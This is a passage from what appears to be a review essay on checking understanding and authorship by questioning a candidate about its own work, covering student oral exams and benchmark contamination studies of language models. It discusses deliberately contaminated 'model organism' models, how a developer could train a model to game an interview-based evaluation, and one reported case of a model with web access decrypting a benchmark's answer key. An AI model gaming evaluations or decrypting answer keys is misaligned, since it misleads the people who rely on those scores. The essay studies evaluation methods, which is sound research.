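Teachers' accounts can be persuasive but are hard to verify. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (Akbar, Challen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of about 70 computing educators. One said that students who had done their own work answered within 30 seconds and knew where to look in their code, while the others spent the full ten minutes searching it. The report doesn't explain how this teacher knew who had done their own work. If the teacher suspected students partly because they answered slowly, the observation is partly circular.

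The closest thing to a proper test involved researchers instead of students. In *greCAPTCHA*, Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) gave 31 researchers, most of them PhD students, two typed exams of eight questions each. One was about a paper of their own, and the other was about a stranger's paper they had received the day before. A model generated the questions and marked the answers. The average score was 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen exam on a researcher's own paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen exam on an unfamiliar paper about 90% of the time.

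This is a clear gap, but the exam would wrongly flag about 20% of authors even at the best cut-off. Suppose 10 students in a class of 100 had not done their own work. Even if an exam with this error rate caught all 10, it would also flag 18 of the 90 honest students, so most of the students under suspicion would be innocent. The error rate might be higher in a new group, because Payan and colleagues used the same results to choose the best cut-off and to measure its error rate.

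They attribute most of these false positives to rigid marking. The judge rejected one participant's account of something that participant had devised. Others got questions about parts of a paper that a co-author had handled. The multiple-choice questions hardly separated authors from non-authors, since participants could look up the answers in the paper. Leaving out those questions made the exam slightly more accurate. This supports the earlier argument that candidates who can see the work need questions whose answers aren't written in it.

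The study may also overstate how well the exam would work against real cheats. Its participants had little reason to study a stranger's paper, whereas someone passing off a paper as their own would prepare. One participant spent five minutes on an unfamiliar paper in their own field and scored 50.6, almost as high as the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. But preparation doesn't always help. Another participant had an AI model explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3.

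An older method tests whether students remember their own wording. Foltýnek, Kancko and Rychly (2025), in *Authorship Verification Using Cloze Test with Large Language Models*, describe experiments from the 1980s in which researchers blanked out every fifth word of an essay and asked students to fill the gaps. Students who had written the essay did better than those who hadn't. But in another experiment, in which undergraduates copied or paraphrased legal documents, scores were also lower when the document was hard to read, so an honest student with a difficult text could look like a copyist. The method would be even less suitable for language models, because they are trained largely to predict words in other people's texts.

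### Fluency, anxiety and stammering

A live exam can fail students who understand their work but can't explain it quickly because they stammer, are anxious or are thinking in a second language. A written exam may penalize these students much less. One student at New York University wrote that the difficulty sometimes lay in expressing thoughts "under pressure in English". The voice agent made this harder because it treated five seconds of silence as a dropped call and asked "Are you there?", often while a student was putting an answer together. Raising the limit to 15 seconds didn't end the complaints, and Ipeirotis and Rizakos plan to use 30. They have not tested whether the marks are equally fair to different groups of students.

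Their main reply is that most large courses can't afford oral exams with human examiners, so the realistic alternative to an AI examiner is no oral exam. They recommend adding adjustable pacing, an ungraded practice run and a text version for students who can't use the voice format before the system is used more widely. They have already added a live transcript so students can see whether the system has misheard them. Some students with accommodations for anxiety said the AI examiner was less stressful than a typical exam, although most of the class found it more stressful than a written one. Workshop participants suggested offering accommodations and a choice of language privately to students who ask for them.

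In the Bar-Ilan exam, students type in Hebrew or English rather than speak. The clock stops while the examiner prepares a question, and students entitled to extra time automatically get three more minutes. Students lose few or no marks for forgetting a variable name. If a student writes that they are panicking or can't continue, the exam ends without a grade and staff can arrange another, though no student has yet needed this. Sarne and colleagues also treat understanding and authorship as separate questions, so that the system doesn't mistake a nervous student for one who didn't write the work.

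Typing should help students who stammer, but it helps slow or anxious students less. Time ran out in 47 of the 461 exams, usually while the student was still writing the last answer. Typing also makes it easier to copy a model's replies, so the university held the exams on locked-down computers in a room with cameras.

Students can rehearse an explanation of their own submission, so educators at the workshop recommended asking them to extend or change it on the spot. But some of the educators had seen students who did the work themselves break down on hypothetical questions. An examiner who relies on questions that are hard to rehearse will catch more students who cheated, but will also fail more who didn't, because these questions can be difficult even for students who did the work.

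A second attempt can correct some of these failures. Bar-Ilan students who retook an exam gained a median of 11 points. Some may have learned more in the meantime, and some had probably been unlucky the first time, since those who came back were mostly students with disappointing marks. If bad luck can lower a student's mark by several points, an examiner shouldn't accuse anyone based on a single short exam.

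## Experiments with models trained on the test

To check whether questioning a model about its earlier answers can reveal that it was trained on the test, researchers train one copy of a model on a benchmark's questions and answers and keep another copy clean. They then give both copies the benchmark and question them about their answers. Because the researchers know which copy is contaminated, they can check whether the questioning identifies it. The contaminated copy is a model organism, meaning a model deliberately given a known flaw to check a test for that flaw. If questioning works as intended, the contaminated copy will beat the clean one on the benchmark but lose its advantage when questioned about its answers.

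Three studies from 2024 and 2025 trained models on test questions. These models had about eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or fewer, so they were far smaller than the leading models of 2026. In all three studies, most of the advantage from this training disappeared once the questions changed. But only the 2024 KIEval study asked such models questions based on their own answers, and its result has more than one possible explanation.

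### KIEval and the copies of LLaMA 2

Yu and colleagues tested KIEval, the five-round interview described earlier, on LLaMA 2 7B, a model Meta released in 2023. They started from the raw version, which could continue a text but had not learned to hold a conversation. They trained one copy, the clean model, only on ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. For two other copies, they added the test questions and answers of ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science benchmark. One was trained on this material as ordinary text before its chat training, and the other during chat training, in the same format as the conversations.

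The interviews followed the earlier procedure, with GPT-4 as both examiner and judge. The examiner saw both the correct answer and the candidate's. The judge could also end an interview if the candidate repeated itself, broke a rule or stepped out of its role. Yu and colleagues switched off random variation in the models' replies so that others could reproduce the interviews. In the table, a perfect interview would score 100.

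| | Clean copy | Saw the test during chat training | Saw the test before chat training | Meta's own chat version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy (%) | 52.8 | 69.8 | 76.8 | 57.8 |
| Interview score | 66.3 | 56.1 | 51.2 | 77.9 |
| Accuracy of replies | 61.7 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 75.3 |
| Logic | 62.1 | 52.3 | 49.9 | 75.9 |
| Relevance | 84.4 | 72.8 | 65.6 | 90.1 |
| Coherence | 69.2 | 60.2 | 54.5 | 80.2 |
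| Conciseness | 70.6 | 57.7 | 49.0 | 74.0 |

In the interview, the three copies ranked in the opposite order. Yu and colleagues conclude that training on the test taught the models to recall its answers but gave them no knowledge they could use elsewhere.

This would explain why the contaminated copies failed to beat the clean one, but not why they did worse. Training on the answers to about a thousand science questions shouldn't reduce a model's knowledge of science. If the extra training had simply not helped, all three copies would have scored about the same. The contaminated copies scored 10 and 15 points lower, which suggests that the training also did some damage.

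The separate marks suggest that the models' conversation skills affected their scores. In the copy that was trained on the test before chat training, the accuracy of replies fell by 11 points, relevance by 19 and conciseness by 22. Yu and colleagues report that the contaminated models tended to wander off the subject or keep repeating the same wrong claim, and that their interviews ended sooner. Meta's own chat version, built from the same raw model, scored only five points higher than the clean copy on the benchmark but almost 12 points higher in the interview. Better chat training can therefore change the interview score about as much as contamination did.

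The examiner's instructions may have lowered the contaminated copies' scores further. Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 that the candidate's answer was "likely to be incorrect" and asked it to challenge the candidate's assumptions. The contaminated copies had usually given the right answer, so they had more correct answers challenged. A model that gives way under pressure would lose marks on those answers, whether or not it had memorized anything.

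KIEval detected a form of contamination that another method, Min-K% Prob, missed. Min-K% Prob looks at the words in a passage to which a model gives the lowest probabilities. If even those probabilities are fairly high, the passage was probably in the model's training data. The method ranked a leaked question above an unleaked one 89% of the time for the copy trained on the test before chat training, but only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing, for the copy trained on it during chat training. The interview score fell for both copies, and an examiner can calculate it from a model's replies alone.

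However, Yu and colleagues could interpret the fall because they had a clean copy for comparison, which an outsider examining a released model doesn't have. Without one, contamination is hard to confirm, as with Yi-6B, a small model from the Chinese company 01.AI that they suspected of it. Yi-6B answered 71.5% of the questions correctly on C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In interviews based on the same benchmark, it scored 55.6, compared with 83.3 for GPT-3.5. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would a good knowledge of Chinese school subjects combined with mediocre chat training. Yi-6B also did slightly better in these interviews than the other small open models, which is some evidence that it knew the material.

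### Altered questions without follow-ups

The contamination experiment by Kim and colleagues, as noted earlier, left out the follow-ups, so it is a test of fresh questions.

The researchers trained two open models, OLMoE and Zephyr-7b, on seven mixtures of data. Four of the mixtures included the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o then rewrote the test questions by replacing numbers with letters or leaving out details. In one original question, a two-pound cake takes 1.5 cups of flour, and the model must work out how much two five-pound cakes would take. The answer is 7.5 cups. The altered version replaces 1.5 with *y*, so the answer becomes 5*y*, and a model that recites "7.5" is wrong.

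The table gives the share of questions each model got right.

| Training data | OLMoE, original | OLMoE, altered | Zephyr, original | Zephyr, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH training set | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| MATH training set and GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| MATH test set | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| MATH test set and training set | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
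| MATH test set and general instructions | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| MATH test set and GSM8K | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

GSM8K is a separate set of simpler mathematics problems. Kim and colleagues give averages of 0.69 on the original questions and 0.12 on the altered ones for the contaminated OLMoE models, against 0.08 and 0.05 for the clean ones. For Zephyr the averages are 0.42 and 0.11 against 0.08 and 0.02. (The contaminated models' scores on the original questions, as listed in the table, average slightly more, at 0.73 and 0.47.)

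Altering the questions removed most, but not all, of the advantage that models gained from training on the test. The fairest comparison is between models trained on the MATH training set alone and models trained on that set plus the test. Adding the test raised scores on altered questions from 0.05 to 0.15 for OLMoE and from 0.01 to 0.17 for Zephyr. These gains could be genuine, since a model can learn a method from a worked solution, but they could also come from partial recall. An altered question keeps the original's structure, so a model might reproduce the memorized solution with *y* in place of 1.5.

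A lower score on altered questions also doesn't prove that a model has memorized the originals. The clean models' scores fell too, as did those of well-known models whose exposure to MATH is uncertain. GPT-4o's score dropped from 55% to 44%, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 40% to 25%. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues told GPT-4o to remove data needed to solve a problem. The cake question still has a neat answer in terms of *y*, but other questions may have become ambiguous. The interviewer also marked more strictly, because it checked a candidate's working as well as its final answer. An examiner therefore needs to know how much an alteration lowers clean models' scores before attributing a fall to contamination.

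### What the follow-ups asked

Kim and colleagues used follow-up questions suited to catching models that had memorized answers. When a model solved a MATH problem, GPT-4o asked it an own-output question, based solely on its solution, to find out whether it understood that solution or had only memorized it. The researchers put these questions to six ordinary models, but not to the OLMoE and Zephyr models they knew had memorized the test.

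After a correct first answer, the six models passed between 82% and 99% of these questions, with GPT-4o scoring highest. After a wrong one, they passed between 7% and 56%, and GPT-4o passed 17%. This gap is weaker evidence than it may seem that follow-ups distinguish models that understand a problem from models that don't, because the type of question depended on the first answer. After a wrong answer, the examiner asked about whatever had caused the error, whether that was a concept, the reading of the problem or a calculation.

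The 17% figure is also based on few questions. GPT-4o's overall pass rate was 93%, so fewer than one in ten of its follow-ups could have come after a wrong answer. On MINT, a mixture of reasoning problems from several benchmarks, GPT-4o passed 96% of follow-ups after correct answers and 82% after wrong ones.

The rates after correct answers are still useful for the calculation in the section on the argument in principle, which requires the pass rates of honest candidates and memorizers. If the six models really worked out their MATH answers, the honest rate on questions of this kind is between 0.82 and 0.99, which is high enough for a short examination to be informative. The contaminated OLMoE and Zephyr models could have supplied the memorizers' rate.

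In one printed interview, Llama 3.1 70B had to write the square root of a long expression in the form *a*√2 + *b*√3 + *c*√5, where *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers, and then multiply *a*, *b* and *c*. The examiner accepted its answer, then asked it how to find *a*, *b* and *c* from the equations *ab* = 52, *ac* = 234 and *bc* = 72.

Llama divided the second equation by the first and wrote *c*/*b* = 9/4 instead of the correct 9/2. From 9/4 it derived *b*² = 32, which is consistent with its mistake, but then gave the square root of 32 as 4. The two errors cancelled out, and it finished with the correct values of 13, 4 and 18.

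A judge who looked only at the final values would have passed this reply. The working suggests that Llama already had the 4, perhaps from earlier in the conversation, and fitted the steps to it. GPT-4o objected to the calculation of *b*, but the mistake it described isn't in the printed reply. Llama agreed that its explanation had been inconsistent, then made the same two errors again. This single case doesn't show that Llama had memorized the problem, but it does show that a judge can learn more from checking the steps of an explanation than from its conclusion.

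### JudgeAgent's questions follow the score

*JudgeAgent* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews a model and generates questions from its responses. According to the published procedure, the questions depend on very little of what the model says.

JudgeAgent first gives the candidate benchmark questions in batches of three. A correct answer earns 1 point if the question is easy, 1.5 if it is medium or has no difficulty label, and 2 if it is hard. The program averages the points over all the questions so far. The next question is easy if the average is 0.5 or less, medium if it is above 0.5 and up to 1, and hard if it is above 1. With unlabelled questions, one correct answer out of three therefore leads to an easy question, two to a medium one, and three to a hard one.

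The program finds material for the new question by picking a term from the batch, such as the name of a disease, and looking it up in a network that links terms appearing in the same reference texts. It moves from term to related term, collecting a passage at each step. GPT-4.1 then uses these passages to write a question and its answer at the chosen level of difficulty. The process can run for up to three rounds.

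GPT-4.1 never receives the text of the candidate's answers when it writes a question. Only the number of right and wrong answers affects later questions, by changing the difficulty level. Two candidates with the same counts but completely different mistakes would get questions from the same source at the same level. JudgeAgent is therefore an adaptive test that generates fresh questions as it runs, rather than own-output questions.

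To test whether the method resists contamination, Shi and colleagues trained three models on questions from two benchmarks. MedQA contains medical examination questions, and MultiHop-RAG contains questions about news articles from late 2023. Each model answered every question five times and got credit if at least three answers were right. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost through training.

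| Model and benchmark | Original questions | New questions, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, MedQA | +20.4 | −4.4 | −1.9 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B, MedQA | +4.8 | −6.2 | −6.8 | −5.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MedQA | +8.3 | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, MultiHop-RAG | +39.7 | +1.3 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Mistral 7B, MultiHop-RAG | +32.7 | −5.0 | −6.0 | −4.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MultiHop-RAG | +42.6 | +6.0 | +3.9 | +3.3 |

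The large gains on the original questions mostly did not carry over to the new ones. The main exception is Qwen on MultiHop-RAG, which kept a gain of 6 points in the first round and about 3 by the third. The training may have taught it some facts about the news stories, which would help less as the questions moved further from the original ones.

Mistral lost about five to seven points on the new questions for both benchmarks, which again looks like damage from the training. Yu and colleagues had a clean copy that went through the same chat training as the contaminated ones, but Shi and colleagues compared each contaminated model with the same model before they trained it. Their figures therefore combine the effect of seeing the test with the effect of further training in general. General damage from training could also hide a real benefit from contamination in the other two models.

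Adjusting the difficulty may introduce another bias. A contaminated model gets more of the original questions right, so JudgeAgent should give it harder new ones. A batch with three right answers leads to a hard question. Llama's accuracy on MedQA rose from 62% to 83% after training, so if its errors are independent, the share of such batches rises from about 24% to 56%. On MultiHop-RAG, the share rises from about 12% to 69%. A contaminated model could then score no better than its clean version on the new questions even if it had learned something useful.

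Shi and colleagues don't say whether each model got its own questions in this experiment. If the clean and contaminated versions answered the same ones, this bias disappears, but the questions no longer follow from each model's own answers, and the experiment becomes an ordinary comparison between old and new questions.

### Fresh questions as the rival method

The experiments on altered and newly written questions therefore support a method that doesn't need an interview. Its several versions protect against different things.

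Altering existing tasks comes closest to what Kim and colleagues did. In the programming comparison mentioned earlier, Kimi-K3.1-Pro lost about 16 points when the requirements or starting code changed slightly. A program can make many such changes and find the new answers by running the code, without a judge. The weakness is that a model that knows the original well may need to adapt only a small part of it.

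Newly published text avoids this problem until later models train on the article and the questions, since a model can't have trained on an article published after its training. Encrypting a test keeps its questions out of automatically collected training data, but a capable model with web access can still decrypt the test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with BrowseComp's answer key.

Another approach is to generate problems from scratch. In *MACEval*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) call their version an interview, in which one model questions another. The interviewer produces new problems and makes them harder until the interviewee fails. One task is to multiply decimals with more and more digits, and another is to find the shortest route through a growing network. The score is the area under a curve of accuracy against difficulty, so a model can score higher by staying accurate for longer or by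 getting further before it fails. For several tasks, a program computes the right answer, which protects the score from the interviewer's mistakes.

The interviewer in MACEval responds to whether the candidate succeeded, much as JudgeAgent does. The coding task comes somewhat closer to testing the candidate on its own work. The candidate writes a program and, after each success, has to meet a further requirement, such as an additional loop or condition. But the interviewer chooses the requirement at random, regardless of how the candidate wrote the program.

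Chen, Sun and colleagues also compared fixed competition problems with versions in which the numbers changed. Averaged over ten levels of difficulty, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved about 20% of the changed problems and 15% of the fixed ones. Memorizing the fixed problems should have produced the opposite result. Either Gemini had not memorized them or the new numbers happened to make the problems easier, and the comparison can't show which. Kim and colleagues' alterations, by contrast, seem to have made questions harder.

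Cost is a minor disadvantage of an interview. Yu and colleagues paid about $27, at the prices of the time, to put one model through 1,000 rounds of questioning. The larger disadvantage is that different models get different questions. An interview would have to be noticeably better at catching memorizers to make up for this.

### An experiment that would separate the two

Finding out whether it does would require the fair comparison proposed earlier, between questions built from a model's own answers and fresh questions. None of the three contamination studies makes this comparison. KIEval has no matching set of fresh questions. Kim and colleagues gave contaminated models altered questions and gave follow-up questions only to other models. JudgeAgent uses only fresh questions.

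An experimenter could train one copy of a model on the test and another copy on a similar number of harmless questions in the same format, so that training would be equally likely to damage either copy. She would then check that both copies converse equally well about unrelated subjects.

Next, both copies would answer the seed questions several times. Where the contaminated copy is right and the clean copy keeps failing, the contaminated copy has probably only memorized the answer. Where both are right, the contaminated copy could probably have solved the problem without having seen the test. The experimenter could then question the contaminated copy about both groups of answers. Since the same model would be answering, a general loss of conversation skills couldn't explain a difference between the groups. But the problems that the clean copy fails will tend to be harder, so the experimenter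 would need to use other models that hadn't seen the test to find follow-up questions of similar difficulty for each group.

For every first answer, one examiner would write a question after reading it. Another would write a question on the same subject after reading only the seed question. Let *h* be the pass rate on answers that the model could have worked out and *m* the pass rate on answers that it had only memorized. The benefit of building questions from the candidate's own answers is then

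(*h*_own − *m*_own) − (*h*_fresh − *m*_fresh).

A positive result would mean that questions built from a model's own earlier answers are better than fresh questions at distinguishing understanding from memory. If the result were near zero, fresh questions would be the better choice because they are simpler to use.

This would take more questions than KIEval used. With *n* independent questions for each of the four pass rates, the standard error of the result can be as large as 1/√*n*. Yu and colleagues took 200 questions from each benchmark, which gives a maximum standard error of 0.07, so random error could easily hide a real benefit of 0.1. With 800 questions, the maximum falls to about 0.035.

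The experiment should also include a model much larger than those in the three studies. A larger model may memorize a benchmark without forgetting how to hold a conversation, and would then not give the wandering replies that lowered KIEval's scores. It may also learn more from the leaked solutions. Olmo 3 improved on problems it had not seen after training on the other half of the same benchmark, which suggests that a contaminated model can do well on fresh questions if they resemble the old ones closely enough. Own-output questions might work better in that situation because they can cover details that similar problems share only by accident, but this is an untested conjecture.

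### Training a model for the interview

A developer who knows that a model will be interviewed can train it for the interview. The nearest evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who trained their clean model to imitate GPT-4's answers to the 80 examples in MT-Bench, the benchmark of two-question conversations. The model's MT-Bench score rose from 3.96 to 5.75 out of 10, although its accuracy on ARC-Challenge hardly changed. So a conversational test with fixed questions is no safer from this kind of training than a multiple-choice one.

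The same training didn't help on KIEval, where the score fell from 62.6 to 57.5. This is mildly encouraging, but Yu and colleagues elsewhere report 66.3 for the clean model instead of 62.6, and the fall is not much larger than that difference. More importantly, the model had been trained for MT-Bench, not for KIEval.

KIEval would be fairly easy to practice for. Yu and colleagues published the examiner's instructions, and the examiner is a model that anyone could use. The seed questions come from public benchmarks, and most of them are multiple-choice. If a candidate answers with a single letter, an examiner with no random variation has only four possible opening questions about a four-option item. Later questions vary more because they depend on the candidate's replies, but the score is a weighted average that counts the early rounds most.

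A developer could run thousands of these interviews, keep the conversations that scored well and train a model on them. The model might then explain its answers better because it understood them better, or it might learn the style of reply that GPT-4 marks highly. To tell these apart, the experimenter could train a third copy on interviews about one half of a benchmark, question it about the other half, and test the same knowledge with problems a program can mark. If the interview score rose while the program's marks stayed the same, the training would have taught the model to do better in interviews without improving its knowledge.

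## Can models answer questions about what they have written?

Testing a model on its own earlier answers works only if honest, capable models usually pass. Studies from 2023 to 2025 found pass rates from about 30% to 97%, depending on the model, the material and how strictly the researchers graded. Most of the models were much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so these rates are a poor guide to how a current model would do. The studies are more useful for understanding what such questions measure.

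### Passages and pictures

The physicist Richard Feynman wrote that he did not understand what he could not create. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposes that models can do the reverse and create what they don't understand. Suppose a person and a model produce equally good work on a task *t*. The hypothesis is that the person will understand such work better, by more than some margin ε:

*g*(human, *t*) = *g*(model, *t*) ⟹ *u*(human, *t*) − *u*(model, *t*) > ε,

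where *g* measures how well each of them produces the work and *u* how well each answers questions about it.

To test this on text, the researchers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write passages and then answer multiple-choice questions with the passages still in view. In one task, the model wrote an article to fit a given summary and then had to pick the summary that matched the article. In another, it wrote a conversation leading up to a given line and then had to pick the best continuation. The researchers used only passages that people had checked and found to do what the task required. Both models made frequent mistakes, and people consistently did better on the same questions.

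The answer options existed before the model had written anything, so these are not quite own-output questions. The choice of options also strongly affects how well a model does. In a related test with existing documents, GPT-4 always picked the right summary when the wrong ones were about something else, but only 19% of the time when the wrong ones differed from it in small details.

The image generator Midjourney made pictures from 100 descriptions, and other models answered 1,871 questions about the pictures, such as whether an object was present. People who had looked at the pictures provided the answer key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for each source of descriptions. BLIP-2 was an open research model, BingChat was Microsoft's chatbot at the time, and Bard was Google's.

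| Source of descriptions | People | BLIP-2 | BingChat | Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 96 | 91 | 80 | 74 |
| PaintSkill | 98 | 89 | 87 | 66 |
| DrawBench | 96 | 85 | 81 | 56 |
| Parti | 97 | 91 | 87 | 59 |

None of these models had made the pictures, so the table can't show whether a model understands its own work. The gap may also have reversed since then. *GENIUS* (2026) reports that newer image models often understand a request but fail to draw it. Even in 2023, the paradox didn't hold everywhere. When GPT-4 had to follow strict writing rules, such as writing a ten-word sentence with "soft" as its third word, it was often better at checking whether its sentence followed the rule than at following it.

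The researchers also asked GPT-4 some handwritten questions about stories it had written, which do count as own-output questions. In one story, three friends spend years "saving money and sketching designs", and then one of them, an architect called Bob, sketches the house they build. When the researchers asked how many times Bob had sketched the house, GPT-4 replied that the story mentioned it once. They marked this wrong, reasoning that Bob had sketched many designs over the years, but the story doesn't say that the earlier sketches were his or that they showed this house. They also marked GPT-4 wrong for saying that the plumbing seemed to come after the walls and roof, although the story lists the work in that order. The researchers were deliberately collecting failures, so these examples give no pass rate, but they do show that a judge can easily mark a defensible answer wrong.

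A larger gap in the comparison is that the researchers did not test how well people answer questions about their own writing, because collecting the writing would have been complicated. They assumed that people would answer almost perfectly, which is doubtful because students and researchers in the oral exams described earlier often gave wrong answers about their own work.

Having written something may also help people less than one would expect. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 33 programmers did some tasks alone and some with a language model. They rated their understanding of the generated code only slightly lower than of their own, and about half reported no difference. Yet all 33 said they generally understand generated code less well than their own. These are opinions, not test results, so a proper human baseline is still missing.

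### Programs

Programs are better material for this kind of test because running the code settles most disputes about the right answer. In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), Lehtinen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write ten different solutions to each of six beginners' exercises, such as finding the longest word in a string, and kept only solutions that passed the exercise's tests. Software that generates questions about students' code then produced 399 multiple-choice questions about these 60 programs, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each answered all of them with the code in view.

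| Question | Number asked | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these are the function's parameters? | 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Which of these are variable names? | 60 | 73% | 98% |
| Which is the last line inside the loop? | 50 | 40% | 72% |
| On which line does the program create this variable? | 60 | 63% | 93% |
| What role does this variable play? | 47 | 83% | 91% |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 16 | 88% | 100% |
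| How many times does the loop run? | 50 | 68% | 86% |
| Which values does this variable take, in order? | 56 | 55% | 70% |
| All questions | 399 | 69% | 88% |

Only the GPT-3.5 column gives a pass rate for a model's own work, since GPT-4 was answering questions about GPT-3.5's programs. One of those programs averages the positive numbers in a list:

```
def averageAllPositiveIntegers(numbers):
    sum_positive = 0
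    count = 0
    for num in numbers:
        if num > 0:
            sum_positive += num
            count += 1
    if count > 0:
        return sum_positive / count
    else:
        return 0
```

The question was which line is the last inside the loop that starts on line 4, and the options were 3, 6, 7 and 8. The right answer is 7. GPT-4 chose 6, then explained that lines 6 and 7 were both inside the loop, but still concluded that the loop ended on line 6.

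Lehtinen and colleagues sorted the wrong answers by the first decisive mistake in each. GPT-3.5 most often described a step that the program doesn't take (31 answers) or miscounted lines (30). GPT-4 made fewer mistakes of both kinds (10 and 13), but in 14 answers, much as in the example, it gave a wrong answer, began a correct explanation, and then made something up to fit the answer. This may be partly due to the instructions, which were to answer and explain. GPT-4 nearly always answered first, before it had worked anything out. In a small informal trial, the answers seemed to improve when the model explained each option before choosing.

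Miscounting lines is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand a program. But leaving out the two kinds of question that ask for a line number raises the overall rates only to about 76% for GPT-3.5 and 90% for GPT-4. Both models did better than the average student on questions that require following a program as it runs.

If honest candidates pass each question 69% of the time, as GPT-3.5 did, an examiner who asks five independent questions and flags anyone who passes three or fewer would wrongly flag 49% of them. With a pass rate of 88%, the examiner would wrongly flag 11%.

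*ReMind* (Gao, Peng and Ren, 2025), published late that year, made a cleaner measurement. Five models solved problems from HumanEval and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder competition problems, and only the problems that all five solved were kept. Each model then had to predict, without running anything, what its own program would return for a series of inputs, and did the same for the other models' programs. A program counted as a pass only if every prediction was right. The table gives the percentage of passes. The figures for other models' programs are averages over the other four, and OpenAI's o1 appears twice because it can be run with more or less reasoning effort.

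| Model | HumanEval, own programs | HumanEval, others' programs | LiveCodeBench, own programs | LiveCodeBench, others' programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 | 52 | 42 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86 | 53 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92 | 82 | 57 | 53 |
| o1, low effort | 96 | 84 | 62 | 54 |
| o1, high effort | 97 | 83 | 64 | 58 |

In one of its failures, DeepSeek-V3 seems to have misread its own code. It had written a correct function that counts the numbers above 10 whose first and last digits are both odd. Given the list 71, −2, −33, 75, 21 and 19, it predicted 4 instead of 3 because it counted −33. The function ignores minus signs when it checks the digits, but by then it has already rejected −33 for not being above 10.

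The LiveCodeBench figures look worse than they are because the marking was so strict. Each program came with about 15 inputs, so a 64% chance of getting every input right would mean about a 97% chance on each one if errors were independent, and a lower chance if they were concentrated in a few programs. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) marked each input separately in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* and found similar rates. They tested four reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the models were right on about 85 to 98% of inputs, depending on the model and the kind of input. However, the programs were the benchmarks' own solutions, not ones the models had written.

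Every model in the *ReMind* study did better on its own programs than on other models' programs for the same problems. Style seems to explain part of this. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote other models' HumanEval programs in its own style before being tested on them, its pass rate rose by about four to eight points.

But a model that reads code well can outscore the model that wrote it. DeepSeek-R1 passed on 90% of the HumanEval programs that DeepSeek-V3 had written, compared with 86% for V3 itself. This amounts to the earlier check of giving the questions to another model, and it suggests that the questions mostly measure how well a model reads code, with some advantage for familiar code.

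### Explanations without the text

Hiding the first answer should stop a model from simply reading from it when questioned. *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025) did this with 20 concepts from each of the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. A model wrote a detailed explanation of each concept, then used it to write multiple-choice questions with an answer key. The questions had to make sense without the explanation. The model reworded each question three times, for a total of 20 versions per concept, and then answered them without seeing the explanation.

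The five models were GPT-4o, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 405B. Depending on the subject, they scored roughly 50 to 90% on MMLU-Pro and roughly 30 to 70% on the questions they had written. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro conclude that models can produce good explanations without fully understanding them.

The format of the questions may account for much of this gap. An MMLU-Pro question has one right option, but the models could write questions with several right options. The published sample question, on graph theory, has ten options, five of them right. If a reply has to name all the right options and no others, a model that judges each option correctly 95% of the time will get the whole question right only about 60% of the time.

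A more basic flaw is that the answer key comes from the model under test. If the model's explanation contains a false claim, the model can base the key on that claim and repeat it in its answer, which then counts as correct. If the key is wrong and the model later gives the right answer, that answer is marked wrong. A model whose key and later answers are each right 90% of the time will score 80% if the two sets of mistakes never fall on the same question, and 100% if it makes exactly the same mistakes both times. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro defend the method as a measure of whether a model is consistent with itself, and say that it tolerates errors in the explanations and questions. That is reasonable for a test of consistency, but a model can be consistent without understanding the subject.

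The graph theory question shows how unreliable an answer key can be. The key marks as correct an option saying that cycles and paths are fundamental to understanding whether a graph is connected. A graph is connected if there is a path between any two of its points, and cycles have little to do with it, so a careful candidate might reject this option and lose the mark. GPT-4o accepted it, in agreement with its own key. Any textbook writer could also have set this question without seeing GPT-4o's explanation. Requiring questions to make sense on their own pushes them towards general knowledge of the subject, which is what fresh questions test.

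The correlation with MMLU-Pro is weak support for using the method in place of a benchmark. The coefficient is 0.361, so scores on one test account for about 13% of the variation in scores on the other. Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro called the correlation strong in the first version of their abstract and moderate in the revision.

The published *p*-value of 0.003 is consistent with a calculation using 65 data points, one for each of five models in 13 subjects. If so, the coefficient mixes differences between models with differences between subjects, so it can't show that the method ranks the models correctly.

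A more useful result concerns the reworded questions. The consistency score for a question and its rewordings is

1 − (*number of different answers* − 1)/(*number of versions*).

Across four versions of what was meant to be the same question, Gemini gave about 1.6 different answers on average (an average score of 0.85), and Claude gave about 1.1 (0.97). So an honest model that knows a subject can still pass or fail depending on how a question is worded.

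### What stays in view and who writes the key

These studies differ on two points that largely determine what a pass means.

| Study | Could the candidate see the first answer? | Where did the answer key come from? | Was it the candidate's own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
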